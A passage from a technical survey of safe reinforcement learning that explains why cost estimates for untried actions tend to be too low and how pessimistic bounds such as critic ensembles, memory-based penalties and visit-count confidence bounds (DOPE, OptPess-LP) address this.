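# Pessimistic Cost Estimates for Untried Actions in Safe Reinforcement Learning

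## Why an untried action is a problem for safe learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep the harm it causes within a set limit, in many applications even while it is still learning. This is hard when the agent considers an untried action, which is one with no record in its data for the state it is in. The full term is an untried state-action pair, because the agent may have tried the same action in other states. For example, a robot may have braked a thousand times on dry concrete but never on ice. To decide whether to take an untried action, the agent has to assume something about the harm the action might do. Pessimistic methods assume more harm than the best guess until data lower the estimate.

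### States, actions and rewards

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation (for a delivery robot, perhaps its position and battery charge), and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. This setup is called a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as one delivery or one game, after which the environment resets.

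A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward if it follows a given policy, usually with a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. The action-value function, Q(s,a), gives the expected total when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that knew Q exactly for the best policy would only have to pick the highest-valued action in each state. In practice, the agent estimates Q from its records, using a table with one entry per state-action pair for small problems and a neural network for larger ones.

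### Cost and the safety budget

One way to discourage harm is to subtract it from the reward. The designer then has to fix an exchange rate in advance, so many deliveries against one crash, and an agent that finds a lucrative enough way to crash will take it. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps two separate accounts. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and call it the prevalent formalism in the field. Alongside the reward, the environment returns a second number, the cost, which measures harm. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the agent's problem is to

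maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the safety budget, the largest expected total cost a policy may incur. Cost has its own action-value function, Q_C(s,a), and a learned approximation of that function is a cost critic.

Many CMDP algorithms turn the constraint back into a penalty internally, training the policy on an adjusted reward r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is the weight on the cost. But they tune λ during training, raising it while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. The designer specifies how much harm is tolerable, and the algorithm finds a suitable λ.

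The cost is often either 0 or 1. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a cost of 1 for a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The undiscounted total for an episode is then also 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of failure. A budget of 0.05 means at most a 5% chance of failure per episode.

A budget of this kind limits an average. A policy that uses all of a 5% budget fails in about one episode in twenty and still satisfies the constraint. Some applications need a limit that holds at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding a torque limit even once may permanently damage a robot arm. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) object that most existing guarantees hold only in expectation or only after learning has finished,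 and that neither is enough where a single violation can do damage. Their example is a Mars rover that must collect samples on terrain of unknown safety.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy to stay within the budget in every episode, including while the agent is still learning. It tolerates some regret during that time, defined as the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best safe policy.

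### Exploration and unavoidable failure

An agent that only repeats what has worked will miss anything better, so it has to explore. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems, noting that exploring means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. The worst outcome in an Atari game is a lost score, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The common exploration methods of the time were not designed to avoid dangerous actions. Epsilon-greedy picks an action at random a small fraction of the time, and R-max treats unexplored actions as if they were highly rewarding.

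For the helicopter, a programmer can write an override that gains altitude whenever the ground is too close. This is a simple relative of what later researchers call a shield, a component outside the learner that restricts or replaces its actions. Such overrides work when the designers can list the possible disasters beforehand, which they probably cannot do for an agent running a power grid. Amodei and colleagues nevertheless thought that a little prior knowledge should often be enough to identify the safer action. For example, a person who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

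An agent with no such knowledge can learn about danger only from the failure signal. Until its first failure, every recorded cost is 0, so the records cannot separate risky actions from harmless ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that, with their own method, an agent trained purely online, from its own trials, must fail a few times. An agent could still avoid failure through luck or by sticking to one harmless routine, but it would then have learned nothing about where the danger lies.

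The solutions to this problem all use outside information. Bharadhwaj and colleagues let the designer seed the agent's records with data from earlier policies. Murali and colleagues assume a set of starting states already known to be safe, because without it the agent could not certify any state and its first action would be unconstrained. Wendl and colleagues start from a baseline policy that is known in advance to be safe but usually earns mediocre reward.

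*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, over and over. Assuming that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, the paper shows that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. It can still count as optimal because the definition compares it with the best policy available from its current situation, and no policy can do better in a trap from which nothing can be gained.

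The theorem applies only to agents that rule out no computable environment in advance and are required to become optimal eventually in all of them. It does not apply if either requirement is dropped. The theorem matters in practice because much of ordinary reinforcement learning theory assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so that the agent can recover from any mistake. Guarantees proved under that assumption do not cover mistakes the agent cannot recover from, such as a destructive crash.

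### Where the number for an untried action comes from

The data an agent has collected cannot alone settle what it should believe about actions it has not tried. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which deals with learning from a fixed set of records, describes the task as answering "what if" questions about a course of action different from the one in the data. Standard machine learning tools assume that a model will face the same kind of inputs it was trained on, but the purpose here is to act differently from the data. An agent that can still act faces the same question whenever it considers an untried action, but it can find the answer by taking the action and bearing the consequences.

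Murali and colleagues' estimator predicts the safety of a state by averaging measurements from nearby states, and it puts a confidence interval around the result. Where no measurement is near enough, the interval is infinitely wide. Every value is then compatible with the data, so any number the agent uses comes from something other than the data.

In a table, it comes from the starting value. A standard update for cost estimates, in the style of Q-learning, is

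Q_C(s,a) ← Q_C(s,a) + α[c + γ min Q_C(s′,a′) − Q_C(s,a)],

where α is a step size, γ the discount factor, c the observed cost, s′ the next state, and the minimum runs over the actions a′ available there. The entry for (s,a) changes only when the agent takes a in s, so an untried action keeps whatever number the programmer wrote in at the start. That number also spreads. If one of the actions in s′ is untried and its entry still reads 0, the minimum will select the 0, and the estimate for the familiar action that leads to s′ will come out too low as well.

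A neural network does not store a separate value for each action, so training on familiar actions also changes its predictions for unfamiliar ones. In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) set ten networks to start with the same high output and trained them on the same few points. Away from those points, the networks' predictions differed widely and did not reliably stay high. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a more regular pattern across eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to move toward a constant close to the best single guess a model could make without looking at the input. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the terms that do not depend on the input dominate the output.

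The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Rashid and colleagues used a regression with a single input, whereas Kang and colleagues limit their claim to high-dimensional inputs and report exceptions even there. Neither group tested a cost critic. If one behaved as Kang and colleagues describe, its prediction for an untried action would move toward the average cost in its data, which is close to zero for an agent that has mostly behaved safely.

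The remaining source of information about an untried action is a prior, an assumption the designer states openly. Murali and colleagues assume that safety changes no faster than a known rate between states, so if a state has a comfortable safety margin, its close neighbours can be inferred to be safe too. The prior can't be left out. Even a designer who claims complete ignorance and treats every crash probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely is assuming an average of 50%.

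### Why optimism is the usual choice

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which considers only reward, mostly favours untried actions. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* explains the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the Q-values start high, untried actions look good, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will explore. Rashid and colleagues give a small example of what happens without optimism, in which one state has two actions, worth 0.1 and 1, and both estimates start at 0. A greedy agent picks one at random, that action's estimate rises above 0, and the agent repeats it forever, so half the time it is stuck with the worse action.

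Their remedy adds a bonus to each reward estimate,

C / (N(s,a) + 1)^M,

where N(s,a) counts how often the agent has taken the action in that state and C and M are positive constants. An untried action receives the full bonus C, and the bonus shrinks with each visit. According to Rashid and colleagues, all the model-free algorithms (those that learn values directly, without a model of the environment) with proofs of efficient exploration in the tabular case relied on optimistic starting values.

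The argument for optimism is that an agent corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. An agent that overrates an action will try it, receive less than expected and lower its estimate, but one that underrates an action may never try it and so never collect the data to correct the mistake. According to the textbook, an optimistic agent can also go on believing in good options for a long time without real evidence. Still, overrating an action usually leads only to some poor reward along the way.

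An optimistic cost estimate is a low one, which places an untried action comfortably inside the safety budget. The agent then takes the action, and if the estimate was wrong, the agent learns this through the failure the budget was meant to prevent. Default settings tend to produce this optimism even when no one has chosen it. Networks commonly start with outputs near zero, which Rashid and colleagues call a pessimistic start because zero is the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative. Since a low cost is good, the same start is the most optimistic one available for a cost that is never negative.

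Cost estimates tend to be too low even for actions the agent has tried. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost estimates of two established algorithms with true values averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates consistently too low during training. They attribute this to noise. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.10 and each estimate is off by 0.05, up or down with equal chance. The smaller of the two estimates is 0.05 three times out of four and 0.15 otherwise, an average of 0.075. An agent that keeps selecting the lowest estimate therefore keeps favoring underestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error. This bias would exist even if the agent had tried every action, and a low guess for untried actions adds to it.

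### The corridor and the ramp

For example, a delivery robot chooses between two routes in each episode. It has used a long corridor many times, and from its records it estimates a 1% chance of crashing there. The corridor earns a reward of 0.5. The robot has never tried the other route, a ramp that earns a reward of 1. The ramp's true crash probability is also 1%, but the robot does not know this. A crash costs 1 and anything else costs 0. The safety budget is 0.05, which allows a crash probability of up to 5% per episode.

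The robot has to enter some number for the ramp. An optimistic guess is 0%, the value the ramp would have in a table filled with zeros. A neutral guess is 1%, the average of the robot's records, which all come from the corridor. A pessimistic guess is anything above 5%, up to 100%. The neutral guess happens to be correct here, but the robot can't tell, because its records would be the same if the ramp caused a crash 40% of the time.

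## What makes a cost estimate pessimistic

A pessimistic cost estimate has to be an upper bound on the true cost that holds with a stated confidence and tightens as data arrive. An estimate can be high enough to rule out an action without being such a bound. If the safety budget allows a 5% chance of a crash, an estimate of 6% for the untried ramp would keep the robot in the corridor, but that estimate would still be far too low if the ramp caused a crash 40% of the time.

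### An upper bound that tightens

With Q_C(s,a) as the true expected cost and Q̂(s,a) as the agent's best guess from its records, an estimate U(s,a) is pessimistic if it meets two conditions:

P[Q_C(s,a) ≤ U(s,a)] ≥ 1 − δ, and

U(s,a) − Q̂(s,a) → 0 as data on the pair accumulate.

Here δ is the chance of error the designer accepts. If the agent collected its records afresh many times and computed the bound each time, the bound would be too low in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions.

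If nothing links the untried ramp's danger to the corridor's, the only valid upper bound on the ramp's crash probability is 1. After n trips without a crash, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because a ramp with a higher crash probability would cause at least one crash in n trips more than 95% of the time. The bound is 26% after ten trips and just under 5% after 59. A fixed estimate of 1 would meet the first condition, since it is never too low, but it would not tighten with more trips. A plain average of past costs includes no safety margin and is often too low.

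Wendl and colleagues define the baseline policy's pessimistic cost as its cost under the worst environment model still compatible with the data. Finding that model is computationally intractable, so they use a somewhat higher upper bound that adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. They prove that the bound tightens as episodes accumulate.

### Every action, or an average over actions

A bound that holds for every state-action pair at once is much more demanding than one that holds only on average over the actions a policy takes. If an agent computes 1,000 separate bounds at 95% confidence, an average of up to 50 can be too low, and an agent looking for low-cost actions will tend to find those. The standard remedy is to divide the error chance among the pairs. For the ramp, reducing the error chance from 0.05 to 0.05/1,000 raises the number of crash-free trips needed from 59 to 194.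 *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) both attach a confidence interval to each pair.

The safety argument in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) relies on a weaker condition, that the average of U over a policy's states and actions is at least the average of Q_C. Any policy that meets this condition and keeps the average of U within the budget also keeps its true expected cost within the budget. Individual estimates may be too low as long as others are high enough to offset them.

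An average bound can fail as soon as the policy changes. Suppose the robot takes the corridor 95% of the time and the ramp 5% of the time, with true crash probabilities of 1% and 40%. Its true average cost is 0.0295. Estimates of 0.04 for the corridor and 0 for the ramp average 0.038, so the average bound holds and the policy is within budget. But the ramp appears to have a lower cost and a higher reward than the corridor. If training moves the policy entirely to the ramp, the estimated cost falls to 0 while the true cost rises to 0.40, eight times the budget. A per-action filter, which blocks any action whose estimated cost exceeds a threshold, needs a bound for every state-action pair, because with these estimates it would have allowed the ramp from the start.

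A method can also build pessimism into the budget. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) requires a policy's estimated total cost to stay below d − ε, where d is the budget and ε is a margin that shrinks each episode. The margin allows for error in the total, but it adds no extra caution for the actions the agent knows least about.

### High numbers that are not pessimistic

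Suppose the robot has driven a third route 1,000 times and crashed 400 times. Its best guess for the crash rate is 40%, and its 95% upper bound is about 42.5%. Both numbers are high because the route is dangerous, and more data will not lower them much. Only the 2.5-point difference between them is pessimism. An estimate of 100% for the untried ramp is not based on any observed crashes.

A large penalty in the reward does not make a cost estimate pessimistic. If the designer subtracts 1,000 from the reward for each crash, a crash matters more, but the agent's estimate of its probability stays the same. When that estimate is 0 for the unfamiliar ramp, the penalty counts only against the familiar corridor, which has a known 1% risk. The expected penalty is 1,000 × 0 = 0 for the ramp and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for the corridor, and the corridor's stays at 10 however often the robot drives there.

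Aversion to rare bad luck is also easy to confuse with pessimism about the unknown. Suppose 100,000 trips have established that a route costs 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. Its expected cost is then 0.05, with almost no uncertainty. A risk-averse agent might use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5% of trips, that average is 1. Another million trips would not reduce it, because it reflects chance in the environment. An untried action, however, may involve no chance at all. The ramp might crash the robot every time or never, and the uncertainty is about which.

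Some algorithms measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, separately from chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between critics, and chance from the spread of outcomes the critics predict. An agent can also be averse to risk from chance while being optimistic about epistemic uncertainty. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) judges costs by their CVaR but explores using a lower bound on that CVaR, so epistemic uncertainty makes an action more attractive.

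### Starting values in tables and networks

A table with every cost entry set to 1 comes close to the definition, because an action's starting value fades only as that action is tried. Gao and colleagues derive that after m updates with step size α, a fraction (1 − α)^m of the initial gap remains. With α = 0.1, that is 35% after ten updates and 1% after 44. A high entry also spreads to other entries less readily than a 0, because the update rule ignores an untried action at 1 whenever a lower-cost action is known.

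The table's estimate doesn't come with a confidence level, though. Its starting value loses influence at a rate set by the step size, whether or not the data justify it. After 44 crash-free trips, the table's estimate for the ramp would be 0.01, while the 95% bound would still be 0.066.

In a neural network, the starting value can fade without any trial of the action. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analyse idealised networks with infinitely wide layers. In that setting, fitting one recorded pair x to a target y changes the prediction for another pair x′ to

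Q₀(x′) + k[y − Q₀(x)],

where Q₀ is the prediction before training and k measures how closely the network's responses to the two inputs are linked. If the network starts at 1 everywhere, the corridor's target is 0.01 and k is 0.8, then the prediction for the ramp falls to 1 + 0.8 × (0.01 − 1) = 0.21. The robot has not driven the ramp once. This drop would be legitimate if routes that resemble each other to the network were also similarly dangerous, but nobody has checked that they are. Rashid and colleagues' regression, in which high starting outputs did not reliably survive training elsewhere, fits this account.

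### Why unadjusted cost critics come out too low

Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to select one that is too low, and this bias grows with the number of actions. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 0.2, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The lowest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the expected minimum estimate is 0.2 − 0.154, or about 0.05. An agent with a budget of 0.05 would often find an action that appears to meet it, even though every action's true cost is four times the budget. With 100 actions, the expected minimum would be about −0.05, even though a true cost can't be negative.

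Training a neural policy has the same effect, even though the policy does not compare a list of actions, because training moves it toward actions with lower predicted cost whenever the weight λ on cost is above zero. The update rule then carries the error back to earlier states, where it can add up. If each step of a ten-step route lowers the estimate by 0.01, the estimate at the start is nearly 0.1 too low.

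Wu and colleagues point out that such errors matter more in cost estimates than in reward estimates. An agent choosing between actions by reward only needs to rank them correctly, and adding 0.1 to every reward estimate doesn't change the ranking. But the agent has to compare each cost estimate with a fixed limit. If every cost estimate is 0.1 too low, a route with a true cost of 0.12 is estimated at 0.02 and passes a limit of 0.05.

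A technique borrowed from reward learning can make cost estimates too low. Reward estimates tend to be too high because the agent picks the maximum, and a common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) applies the same remedy to its safety critics to prevent overestimation, but the lower of two cost estimates is the less cautious one.

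### Adding the spread of several critics

Wu and colleagues train several cost critics with different random starting weights on the same records. They then replace the single estimate with

U(s,a) = mean + k × standard deviation,

where both statistics run over the critics' predictions for that pair and k sets the degree of caution. The idea is that the critics agree where data have pinned down the answer and differ elsewhere. The excess then shrinks with data, as the definition requires.

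The formula has no stated confidence level. If four critics had independent, normal errors centred on the true cost, k = 0.5 would give a valid upper bound for a single pair about 77% of the time, and k = 2 about 98%. Critics trained on the same records do not have independent errors, so the real figures are probably lower. Wu and colleagues used four or six critics and set k to 0.5 in all but one task, where they used 0.8.

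They first tested the formula on a standard off-policy learner, which also learns from data collected by its earlier policies, and compared its cost estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes. The unadjusted estimates were far too low, and the policy often broke its limit. Adding the spread with k = 2 raised the estimates and lowered the actual cost. Their full algorithm, CAL, also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the estimated excess over the limit. This keeps the policy from swinging back and forth, so the agent gathers data in one region and the critics' predictions there converge.

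Wu and colleagues ran CAL with six random seeds on two groups of simulated tasks, in which robots either steered around obstacles or ran under a speed limit. CAL had fewer violations during training than three off-policy competitors and earned more reward from small amounts of data. In most tasks it made 20 updates per environment step, more than the competitors. To check whether the extra updates explained CAL's advantage, Wu and colleagues raised the competitors' update rates on two tasks. This improved the competitors' reward but not their compliance with the limit.

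The clearest evidence for adding the spread comes from varying k within CAL. With k = 0, violations rose markedly, and on two of the obstacle tasks the policy never settled within its limit. Larger values generally lowered cost, but very large ones reduced reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same formula to learn from fixed records, and also notes that the formula narrows the set of policies the agent may choose from.

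Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on an advertising platform, with 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The bidding policy could change only once a week and had to meet each advertiser's target return. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target in 17.3% of cases, against 19.5% to 23.1% for four competitors, and brought in more than twice the payments of the best of them. This is an improvement but far from a guarantee, and the trial did not separate the effect of the added spread from that of the rest of the algorithm.

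In one obstacle task, the supposed upper bound was not above the true cost early in training. The paper attributes this to costs being rare in that task, which makes them hard to learn. A failure this early is especially serious for an agent that must be safe from the start.

Other methods combine the critics differently. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses the highest prediction, which the paper calls a heuristic. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) has each critic predict a range of possible costs, pools the predictions and discards the lowest.

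Taking a maximum reduces the selection error but does not remove it. In the example of ten actions, taking the higher of two independent estimates for each action would raise the expected minimum from 0.05 to about 0.13, still below 0.2. In two obstacle tasks, Gao and colleagues also found that taking the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, which they attribute to the remaining correlation between the two networks.

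### Adding cost near remembered danger

Gao and colleagues use information other than disagreement. Their method, MICE, stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to any new state that resembles them. It compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers, finds the ten nearest states in memory and computes

added cost = √(Σ ξ / (distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001.

If all ten neighbours match the current state exactly, the result is √10, or about 3.2. The result is 0.95 if each neighbour is at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if each is at a distance of 1. MICE then rescales the added cost and multiplies it by a weight that rises when the critic's estimates are too low, falls when they are too high and fades during training. The memory keeps only states from the most recent policy's data, so that it stays relevant to the agent's current behaviour.

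The main experiments tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, four involving navigation and four involving running under a speed limit, with six seeds, ten million steps and a cost limit of 25. MICE had fewer violations than four established methods, with similar or better reward, and in the running tasks it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Its cost estimates were higher than those of the unadjusted methods and approached the true values.

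Replacing the memory with a fixed added cost of 3, 5 or 15 gave worse results than MICE in all three cases, and an added cost of 5 led to more violations than 3. So it mattered where the extra cost was added, and simply raising the estimates was not enough.

MICE corrects a bias by adding cost where the agent has already met danger, so it does not supply a pessimistic estimate for an untried action. If the ramp resembles none of the places where the robot has crashed, the added cost is close to zero, however little the robot knows about ramps. The proof that MICE's estimates converge to the true costs applies to estimates stored in a table and assumes that the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often, which an agent avoiding danger will not do.

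### When critics agree and are still wrong

A critic ensemble protects against unfamiliar situations only when its critics disagree about them. Suppose five critics, all trained on corridor trips, estimate the probability of a crash on the ramp at 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%. The mean plus two standard deviations is 1.3%, comfortably within the budget. The critics agree because they learned from the same trips, which contain no information about the ramp.

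Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, tested what disagreement between cost critics detects. They examined 223,607 recorded steps from 15 trained policies across three simulated tasks, with five cost critics per policy. The critics' predictions were strongly correlated, at 0.917 on average. The paper scores disagreement by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Disagreement scored 0.520 at identifying the largest tenth of prediction errors, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and 0.568 at telling the policy's own actions from altered versions in the same state. Some of the altered actions may have been close to ones the critics had seen in training, which would make the second test harder.

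In a second experiment, Hou and colleagues removed a defined region of states, or of states and actions, from the data and trained new critics on the rest. As a control, they trained others on an equal amount of data drawn from all regions. Removing the region raised the score for recognising it by disagreement from 0.585 to 0.753 under one definition of the region and from 0.571 to 0.670 under another. Noise added to the training targets did not account for the gain. Disagreement therefore responds to missing data, but even at 0.753 it ranks the familiar case as more uncertain about a quarter of the time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, likewise treats disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete measure of it.

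Critics can share an error because they share a training target. In Hou and colleagues' method, all five critics learn from the same estimate of future cost, so a bias in that estimate affects every critic without making them disagree. In reward learning, where pessimism means a low estimate, many algorithms build the caution into a common target and train every critic on it. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this produced estimates above the unadjusted average in 221 of 1,000 simulations with simple linear models, so the intended penalty became a bonus. They show that this reversal cannot occur if each critic learns from its own target and the algorithm applies the caution only afterward. Wu and colleagues' cost critics learn from separate targets.

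Separate targets do not help when the data contain no sign of danger. Training each critic on a different random sample of the records, a common way to make critics differ, does not help either, because if every record shows a cost of 0, so does every sample. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as a basic limit of resampling, which cannot represent uncertainty that does not come from the observed data. They add to each critic a second network with random weights that training never changes. Where there are data, the trainable network learns to cancel the random one. Elsewhere, the random networks can still make the critics' estimates differ. The size of the differences depends on the scale of the random networks, which the designer has to choose.

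## Pessimism from visit counts and confidence bounds

Critics trained on the same records can give similar cost estimates for an action that appears in none of them. Visit counts avoid this problem because an untried action has a count of 0 regardless of the rest of the data. When a problem has few enough states and actions to list in a table, the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state and turn every count into an upper bound on cost. The strongest guarantees for safe exploration hold in such problems.

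The main algorithms share a setup with S states and A actions, in which the agent learns over K episodes of H steps each. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so an episode costs at most H. The agent starts without knowing the costs or the transition probabilities, but in every episode, including the first, it has to follow a policy whose expected total cost is within the budget d. Being under budget in one episode doesn't make up for exceeding it in another. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, note that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash.

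### From counts to a pessimistic cost

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, present an algorithm whose name stands for doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration. Its pessimistic cost for one step is

c̄(s,a) = ĉ(s,a) + b(s,a) + H·w(s,a).

The first term, ĉ, is the average cost the agent has observed for the pair. The second is a bonus for uncertainty about that average,

b(s,a) = √(2 ln(6SAHK/δ) / n),

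where n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n bounded observations is likely to fall from the true mean. Four times as many visits halve the bonus.

The third term covers uncertainty about where the action leads. For each possible next state, the agent has an observed frequency p̂ with an error margin of

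√(4p̂(1 − p̂)L / n) + 14L / (3n), where L = ln(2SAHK/δ),

and w is the sum of these margins over all S next states. Since the rest of the episode can cost at most H, an error of w in the probabilities can change the expected future cost by at most H·w.

The logarithms contain the numbers of states, actions, steps and episodes because the bounds have to hold for all of them at once. DOPE keeps a separate count for each step of the episode, so an action tried only at step 3 still counts as untried at step 4. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy DOPE uses is within the budget.

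At zero visits, the formula treats n as 1 and sets the average cost and all the frequencies to 0. What remains is

√(2 ln(6SAHK/δ)) + (14/3)·H·S·L.

The smallest problem in Bura and colleagues' experiments has three states in a ring, two actions (move to the next state or stay), six steps per episode and a budget of 3. With 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, which gives 95% confidence overall, an untried action has a pessimistic cost of about 1,720 (6.6 + 1,713).

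A whole episode can't cost more than 6, so this bound is valid but very loose. Even if everything else had zero cost and were perfectly known, a budget of 3 would let the agent try the action in 3/1,720 of its episodes, or about 0.2%. If the estimate were capped at 6, the agent could try it in half of them. Some later algorithms use caps. For example, Stradi and colleagues limit the margin on each step's cost to 1.

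### Why the agent needs a baseline policy

In the first episode every pair is untried, so no policy passes the pessimistic test. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), which replaces the table with linear functions, has the same problem early in learning.

A less cautious formula would not remove the difficulty. If a robot faces two untried routes and knows only that one of them always causes a crash, whichever it picks first may be the bad one. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and others that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both stay safe in every episode with high probability and keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes. This is true even in problems with a single state.

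The usual solution is to give the agent a baseline policy whose expected cost, d_b, is known and below the budget, d. The slack is Δ = d − d_b. Stradi and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. A delivery robot can stay parked, for example, though a helicopter in flight can't safely do nothing.

DOPE runs the baseline for an initial phase of K₀ episodes. This shrinks the penalties on the pairs the baseline visits until the baseline itself passes the pessimistic test, but it teaches the agent nothing about actions the baseline never takes. After that, the agent can use any room left under the budget to try other actions. The penalties shrink roughly as 1/√n, so getting them below Δ takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/Δ². Bura and colleagues prove that K₀ is of order S²AH⁴/Δ², ignoring logarithms.

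### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

A penalty on uncertain actions keeps the agent safe but also discourages it from learning. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* offsets this with OptPess-LP, an algorithm that uses the same uncertainty to raise the estimated reward. OptPess-LP follows the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between d_b and d. After that, in each episode it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

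It finds this policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and the expected reward and cost are sums weighted by those frequencies.

OptPess-LP evaluates every policy in a single model of the environment, built from the observed frequencies. DOPE adds a second form of optimism by letting the planner choose, along with the policy, the transition probabilities within the error margins that make the plan look most rewarding. For an untried action the margins rule out nothing, so the planner can choose a model in which the action leads straight to the best state. The plan stays safe because the H·w term in the cost covers the gap between the chosen model and the true one.

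DOPE's penalties also fall faster where the environment is predictable. OptPess-LP adds (1 + HS)·√(Z/n) to the average cost, with Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ), however regular the transitions are. In DOPE's margin, the slowly shrinking part contains p̂(1 − p̂), which is 0 if an action has always led to the same state. In the three-state problem every action has a fixed result, and at 95% confidence over 100,000 episodes the penalties per step are:

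| Visits so far | OptPess-LP | DOPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1,720 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 17.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

DOPE is far more pessimistic than OptPess-LP at first but far less pessimistic later. Suppose the baseline in this problem always moves on, which costs nothing and leaves a slack of 3. Under DOPE's formula, the baseline's pessimistic cost falls to the budget after about 4,300 episodes. OptPess-LP's rule would keep the agent on the baseline for about 127,000 episodes, longer than the whole run.

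### What slack pays for

Ignoring logarithms and terms that do not grow with K, the two regret bounds are

OptPess-LP: (H³/Δ)·√(S³AK)

DOPE: (H³/Δ)·S·√(AK).

DOPE's bound is smaller by a factor of √S, which is 10 in a problem with 100 states. Both bounds grow with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero.

The bounds describe how regret grows but are a poor guide to its size. Bura and colleagues drop terms that do not depend on K, including one of order S⁴H⁹A/Δ². For the three-state problem with a slack of 3, that term is about 180 million, while the largest possible regret in 100,000 episodes is 600,000 if each step earns at most 1.

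Both bounds contain the factor 1/Δ because the agent has to dilute uncertain policies with the baseline. Suppose the best safe policy uses the whole budget, and lack of data raises its pessimistic cost to d + e. The agent can't run it in every episode, but it can run it with probability q and the baseline otherwise, provided that

q(d + e) + (1 − q)d_b ≤ d.

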